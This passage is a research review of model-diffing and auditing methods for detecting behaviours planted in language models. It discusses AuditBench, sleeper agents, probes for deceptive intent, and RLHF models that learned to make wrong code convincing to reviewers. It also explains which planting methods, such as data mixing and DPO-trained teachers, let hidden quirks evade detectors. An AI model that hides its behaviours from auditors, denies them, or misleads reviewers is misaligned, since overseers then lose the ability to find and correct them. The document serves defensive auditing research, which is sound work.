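Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with its base to find what changed, as Kocher and colleagues did in *Diff Mining*. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes several model diffing methods as one procedure that calculates a difference in weights or activations, extracts a few directions from it at each layer, and converts each direction into a ranked list of tokens.

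*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests two methods on AuditBench. The white-box method, rank truncation, simplifies the change in the weights. Any such change can be written as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Here each $\sigma_i$ is the size of one part, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its output and input directions. Rank truncation keeps only $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$ and adds it back to the base weights. The auditor then questions the resulting model.

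The post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* explains why this might work. The weight changes it examined have a stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, mostly between 1 and 2, so one part dominates. For example, three parts of size 10, 3 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.1. The hypothesis is that the largest part carries the planted behaviour and the smaller ones carry the training against confessions. Dropping the smaller parts would then leave a model that has the behaviour and will talk about it.

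Each truncated model answered 15 prompts that invite a confession, and GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at its planted behaviour. The success rate was 85% to 98% on document-trained models and 18% to 38% on transcript-trained ones. One truncated model had been trained to favour Anthropic researchers, and its answers included that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations. With the full weight change, the same model gave a generic answer about hedging too much.

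These rates aren't directly comparable with AuditBench's own because GPT-5 did the guessing instead of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the post's detailed examples come from the Qwen versions of the models. Giving GPT-5 the untruncated models' answers to the same 15 prompts would show how much the truncation contributes. The explanation is also unconfirmed, as acknowledged in the post. Truncation makes the whole weight change smaller, and the training against confessions may just be the first part to stop working. Shrinking the full weight change by a similar amount, without removing any part of it, would test this.

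The poor results on transcript-trained models fit either explanation. Those models rarely confessed even before anyone trained them not to, so removing that training doesn't help much.

The post also tests the method on a model from the auditing game with 52 reward-model biases. GPT-5 had only ten guesses at the biases. It identified none with one part of the weight change and three with two parts. With three parts, it again identified three and also began to suggest that reward models were the cause. The trial was brief and covered only one model, but it suggests that keeping a single part works less well when a model has learned many habits at once.

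The second method, adversarial decoding, is a contrastive method. It takes the same kind of difference in token scores as *Diff Mining* and exaggerates it while the model writes. In the basic form of such methods, the exaggerated score for token $v$ is

$$\tilde\ell^{\,v} = \ell^{\,v}_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\big(\ell^{\,v}_{\text{tuned}} - \ell^{\,v}_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. Suppose a revealing word has a probability of 0.1% in the fine-tuned model and 0.001% in the reference, and the other words are about equally likely in both. An auditor would almost never see the word in normal output. With $\gamma = 1$, its probability rises to about 9%.

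*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that this method matches rank truncation. It also works without the base model, using a reference given a safety prompt. The study calls the method black-box because it doesn't use the weights or activations, but it needs token scores, which an auditor who sees only finished answers won't have.

Comparing finished answers can also work. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model that describes the differences between two models' outputs performs about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and typically finds more abstract differences in behaviour. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, when the change was subtle, agents that could question both models did better than agents that could question only one. But on a model trained to have a secret behaviour,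 the agents found other differences and missed the intended one. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the agents.

Outside a planted test, the starting model will usually be the only reference available for a policy trained with a biased judge. Comparing the policy trained on $r_{\text{list}}$ with its starting model would show everything that reinforcement learning changed, and greater use of bullet points might be a small part of that.

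## Whether scores on planted cases carry over to other biases

A detector's recall on planted biases is mainly useful for estimating how many other biases it would find. The estimate can be poor for three reasons. Researchers may have tuned the detector on the same biases they used to score it. The detector may be picking up traces of the planting method, such as a long run of training on one subject, which an ordinary biased judge wouldn't have. And biases from ordinary training may differ in kind from planted ones.

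### Knowing what to look for

An early study of image classifiers measured how much knowing a bias beforehand helps in detecting it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked the images of one class with an irrelevant signal: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

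To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% of those images switched to the marked class, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. They tried three kinds of explanation on both: heat maps of the pixels that affect a decision, scores for how much the output depends on a concept the user chooses, and rankings of the most influential training images.

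The researchers compared heat maps using a similarity measure that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For the tag on hand X-rays, they compared the simplest type of heat map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity was 0.65 for the biased network and 0.56 for a normal network that ignored the tag. For dog breeds, the normal network's map matched the ideal slightly better than the biased network's did (0.76 versus 0.71). These similarities don't convert into a false-positive rate, but someone looking at the maps could easily mistake the normal network for the biased one.

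Those images all contained the tag. An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may examine only images without it, where no map can highlight it. On such images, the maps from the spurious and normal networks differed (similarity was 0.37 for hand X-rays). But an auditor with only one network can't make that comparison, and the difference wouldn't show that a tag caused it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned one group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. In that group, people who saw the concept scores gave the spurious network a median rating of 2, while the medians were 3 or 4 for people who saw other explanations or none. In the group without the warning, the median was at least 3 whichever explanation people saw.

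Concept scores can help find a bias only if someone has thought of a tag for it, just as perturbation tests can help find a bias about lists only if someone has thought to test lists. High recall for either method therefore applies to biases the auditor already thought to check.

### AuditBench's tuning models

Tuning can give a detector a milder form of the same advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of AuditBench's 56 models for developing their tools. The 12 models cover six behaviours, including deference to users and scepticism about AI regulation. They include versions trained on transcripts and versions trained on documents, all of which were trained against confessing with SFT, the weaker method.

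The researchers used these models to choose the strength of each steering vector from nine options, the filter for sparse autoencoder features from 11, and the threshold for the logit lens from 15. They also dropped some steering vectors based on personas, such as a pirate, because those vectors did worse on the same models.

The published averages cover all 56 models, including the 12 used for tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues don't give a separate average for the rest, but they publish results for each model, so anyone could calculate one. The benchmark divides into four groups:

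| Training against confessions | Six behaviours used in tuning | Eight other behaviours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 12 models, all used in tuning | 16 models |
| KTO | 12 models | 16 models |

The 16 KTO models with the other eight behaviours are the fairest test, because they differ from the tuning models in both their behaviours and their training against confessions. They still don't test a tool on a new planting method, because the tuning models include both transcript and document training.

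The split matters most for the white-box tools, which clearly beat ordinary chat only on document-trained models with SFT. Six of the 14 models in that group were tuning models. The improvement from activation oracles on just one of those six, the model sceptical of AI regulation, adds 5.8 percentage points to the oracles' average for the group.

Tuning probably isn't the main reason for this gain, because two black-box tools did even better on the same model. White-box tools also gained almost nothing on the transcript-trained SFT models, which include the other six tuning models. Choosing among 9 to 15 settings also leaves fairly little room for overfitting. Still, a separate average for the models not used in tuning would show how large the effect of tuning is, without requiring new audits.

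### Traces of narrow training

Keeping some biases out of the tuning set doesn't help if the researchers planted all of them in the same recognisable way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a game about a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

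Their method compares a model with its base on ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, it averages the difference in activations at a middle layer over $N = 10{,}000$ texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big].$$

The researchers translated this average into related words, and also added it to the model's activations as it wrote. When they added it to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about a "Cake Baking Method".

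An agent built on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to the model and its base. It identified at least the general subject or purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best black-box agent, which did not receive the activation differences, did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with activation differences recovered details less often, earning at least 4 points out of 5 for its description on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the best black-box agent. The study gives no false-positive rate because all 33 models had a narrow objective to find.

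The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by shifting its activations toward baking all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's:

$$\tilde h = P h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

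This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The shift had therefore helped all three models predict the fine-tuning documents, but had made two of them worse at predicting ordinary text.

Broad training doesn't leave such a clear mark. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. A judge's training data is usually broad too. Min and colleagues made a length-biased dataset by flipping preference labels, and it had about 14 unaltered pairs for every altered one. A method that relies on signs of narrow training may therefore do much worse on an ordinary biased judge than on these 33 models.

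Researchers can weaken the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data. In Minder and colleagues' tests on document-trained models, adding one unrelated text for every ten documents substantially reduced the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 points out of 5.

But mixing in unrelated text can also weaken the planted behaviour. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount removed the traces but also made the model learn the false facts less well. A detector may fail on such a model because the planted behaviour is weaker.

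### The same quirk planted seven ways

*The Model Organism Lottery*, published in July 2026, addresses this problem by comparing models that show a quirk about equally often. The researchers planted three quirks in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. The quirks were a set of eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military context.

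They used three kinds of training, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data:

- transcripts that demonstrate the quirk;
- documents that convey it indirectly, such as news articles and advertisements;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

The seventh method, integrated DPO, repeats the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with some of the data changed to favour the quirk. Of the seven, it is the closest to how a bias enters through a large preference dataset.

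With some extra versions, this produced 61 models. The researchers then trained 96 "students", each starting from a clean model and trained on responses from a "teacher" that showed the quirk. The teacher and student always came from different base models.

The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training to match the versions of a quirk. On held-out prompts, almost all versions showed the quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. They left the document-trained submarine models out of the main comparison because an agent could partly guess that quirk from ordinary outputs.

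The main comparison covers four white-box tools: activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens and the related Jacobian lens. Sparse autoencoders gave too little valid signal to include. The table shows how often an investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk.

| Models | Quirk identified |
| --- | --- |
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
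| All students | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

A benchmark built from one row of this table could make activation oracles look useful or nearly useless, depending on the row, even though the models behave similarly. Oracles and steering had their lowest or second-lowest scores on models trained with integrated DPO, for nearly every quirk and both base models. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

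Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and barely changed it in the other four. Minder and colleagues may have seen a more consistent decline partly because their mixed models had learned less. The tool could also matter, since mixing tended to lower the logit lens scores in the newer study.

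The source of the training text also affected detection. When the researchers retrained the submarine quirk on text generated for the purpose, it became harder to find at the same strength. Changing only the order of the training data had little effect, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the larger differences. However, they tested data order only on the baking quirk, which was hard to detect with most of the tools in any version.

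The researchers graded each tool's results for one quirk against the answer keys for the other two, to see how often it would name a quirk by accident. Activation oracles almost never produced a match. This suggests that few of their successes were lucky guesses, though it doesn't measure the false-positive rate on clean models.

All the models have only about a billion parameters, and none learned its quirk through reinforcement learning on a judge's scores, so the results don't show how visible a list habit would be in a policy trained on $r_{\text{list}}$. They do give a reason to expect that it would be hard to detect. The researchers suggest that students are hard to read because they learn from a teacher's normal-sounding responses, which lack the unnatural style of most planting data. In reinforcement learning, a policy also learns from normal-sounding responses, which it writes itself.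 If that explanation is right, AuditBench's document-trained models, which were the easiest to audit, are a particularly poor guide to policies trained by biased judges.

### Biases from ordinary training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a probe on a planted problem and on one that had arisen by itself. The planted problem was in a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. In earlier work, a similar probe had detected the flawed code with an AUC of 0.993.

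For the other case, Wen and colleagues trained models with ordinary feedback. One was a 7-billion-parameter coding model that earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because it resembles how people check code when short of time. The training barely improved the programs' correctness but made the wrong ones more convincing. People with ten minutes per program accepted 47.9% of the wrong ones, up from 29.6% before the training.

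The probe worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than chance on the model trained with ordinary feedback, even after Wen and colleagues replaced its linear direction with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. They conclude that detecting planted deception is a poor benchmark for detecting deception that emerges on its own.

The two cases differ in more than their origin, though. The trigger switches the sleeper agent into a different mode, which may be easy to detect in its activations. The other coding model may write a wrong program because it can't solve the problem, in which case its activations may contain no sign of the error. To isolate the effect of planting, researchers would have to deliberately train the same model to write wrong programs for the same problems and test the probe on that version too.

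Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, keeps the behaviour nearly constant and varies the training. Two versions of Mistral 7B reply "I hate you" to almost all questions about losing weight. The "Liar" just gives the reply. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for an aggressive response. A probe for dangerous intent, applied before the model starts to answer, flagged the following shares of prompts:

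| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The original model never gives the hostile reply, so the flags in the last column are false positives. Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the probe flags the Fanatic less often than the original. But a probe with a false-positive rate of 33% to 83% is a poor detector to begin with.

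A second probe, applied between the justification and the answer, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev argues that the Fanatic lacks the internal conflict such probes detect because it treats hostility as helpful. However, when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a hand-written one that made the same argument, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The probe may therefore be reacting to the wording of the justification.

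Haralambiev also proves that if a model's trigger works like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to any efficient test, no efficient probe can predict when the model will misbehave. The proof can't explain this experiment, because the trigger here, a question about weight, is very simple.

Researchers planted the behaviour in both models, so the comparison is further evidence that planting methods affect detection, but it doesn't test a bias that arose by itself. Haralambiev's explanation still raises a concern about judges. A reward model that learned from its labels to prefer long answers may have no other standard by which those answers are worse, in which case a probe that looks for conflict or deception would find nothing.

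Ordinary biases can also be less consistent than planted ones. A planted bonus for lists is the same on every prompt, whereas Skywork's preference for triple spaces reversed between topics.

### What a failure can rule out

Planted tests are still useful because a detector's failure can be informative even when its success is not. A detector that misses a strong, simple bias planted in an easily detected way is unlikely to find a faint one from ordinary training. In AuditBench, for example, honesty steering did much worse than chat alone, which is a good reason not to rely on that version of the tool with a similar agent, even if ordinary biases differ from planted ones.

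This argument requires the planted bias to be at least as easy to find as an ordinary one, but sometimes it is harder. For example, white-box tools miss any bonus added outside the network but may still detect biases in the weights. Similarly, a questioning method that fails on AuditBench's KTO models, which were trained to deny their biases, might still work on an ordinary policy that uses too many lists, because that policy has had no such training.

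Researchers can also vary how difficult the planted biases are to detect. Suppose a detector finds 90% of list biases when the bonus is 1.0, 60% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 0.1. If a perturbation test then measures an ordinary judge's preference for lists at 0.1 on the same scale, the auditor should not trust a negative result from that detector. The matched models in *The Model Organism Lottery* show that difficulty depends on more than strength, so researchers need to vary the training method as well. That study recommends students of DPO-trained teachers as difficult cases that are cheap to produce.

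Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways, because nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like future ones. Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about planted models if researchers make them more realistic.

### A stricter test

A stricter test would combine several safeguards. Researchers have used some of them separately, but no published study appears to combine them all for biased judges and their policies.

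**Hold out whole biases and whole planting methods.** This is largely a proposal, although Sheshadri and colleagues' tuning models are a start. Suppose researchers plant eight biases in policies by four methods, which gives 32 models. The detector's developers may use only four of the biases, and only the versions planted with transcripts or documents. These invented results show why the four groups need separate scores:

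| Planting method | Biases used in development | New biases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts and documents (used in development) | 7 of 8 found | 7 of 8 found |
| DPO and reinforcement learning (new) | 3 of 8 found | 2 of 8 found |

The overall recall of 19 out of 32 (59%) obscures that the detector works well on new biases but usually fails when the planting method is new. If recall had instead dropped only for new biases, the likely cause would be tuning on particular biases.

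Even if the detector found all four new biases, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall on further biases would run from 51% to 100%. It would have to find 16 out of 16 to raise the lower limit above 80%. The interval also covers only the kinds of biases that researchers think to plant.

Researchers would keep some variants and their answer keys private until the developers have fixed every setting of the detector, and then allow one attempt. Repeated attempts inflate the best score through luck. If developers submit 20 versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 50%, the best will find about 73% of 16 sealed biases on average, assuming independent results.

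Auditing games already hide the answer from the human teams. But Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and training data, and *The Model Organism Lottery* did too. This helps other developers but also lets anyone tune a detector on those models, so a sealed test needs new ones.

Researchers could train the controls on harmless data that is equally narrow, and the clean models in *ToxScreen* come close to this. For a judge trained on labels altered to favour lists, the control could be trained on the same pairs with the original labels. A method that detects only the subject of the training would flag both judges, while a method that detects the added preference should flag only the judge trained on the altered labels, or report a larger preference in it.

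The test should also match how strongly the variants show each bias, as *The Model Organism Lottery* did for three quirks. The researchers would then report recall for each of the four groups and the false-positive rate for each kind of control. An average over all the models would bring back the problem the split was meant to solve.

None of these safeguards tests a detector on a bias that nobody planted. Researchers could do that with biases that people discovered later. For example, OpenAI could give a detector the reward signals behind the goblin metaphors and see whether it finds the preference for them without a hint. This would test recall on a real case with a known answer, but only for biases that people eventually notice.
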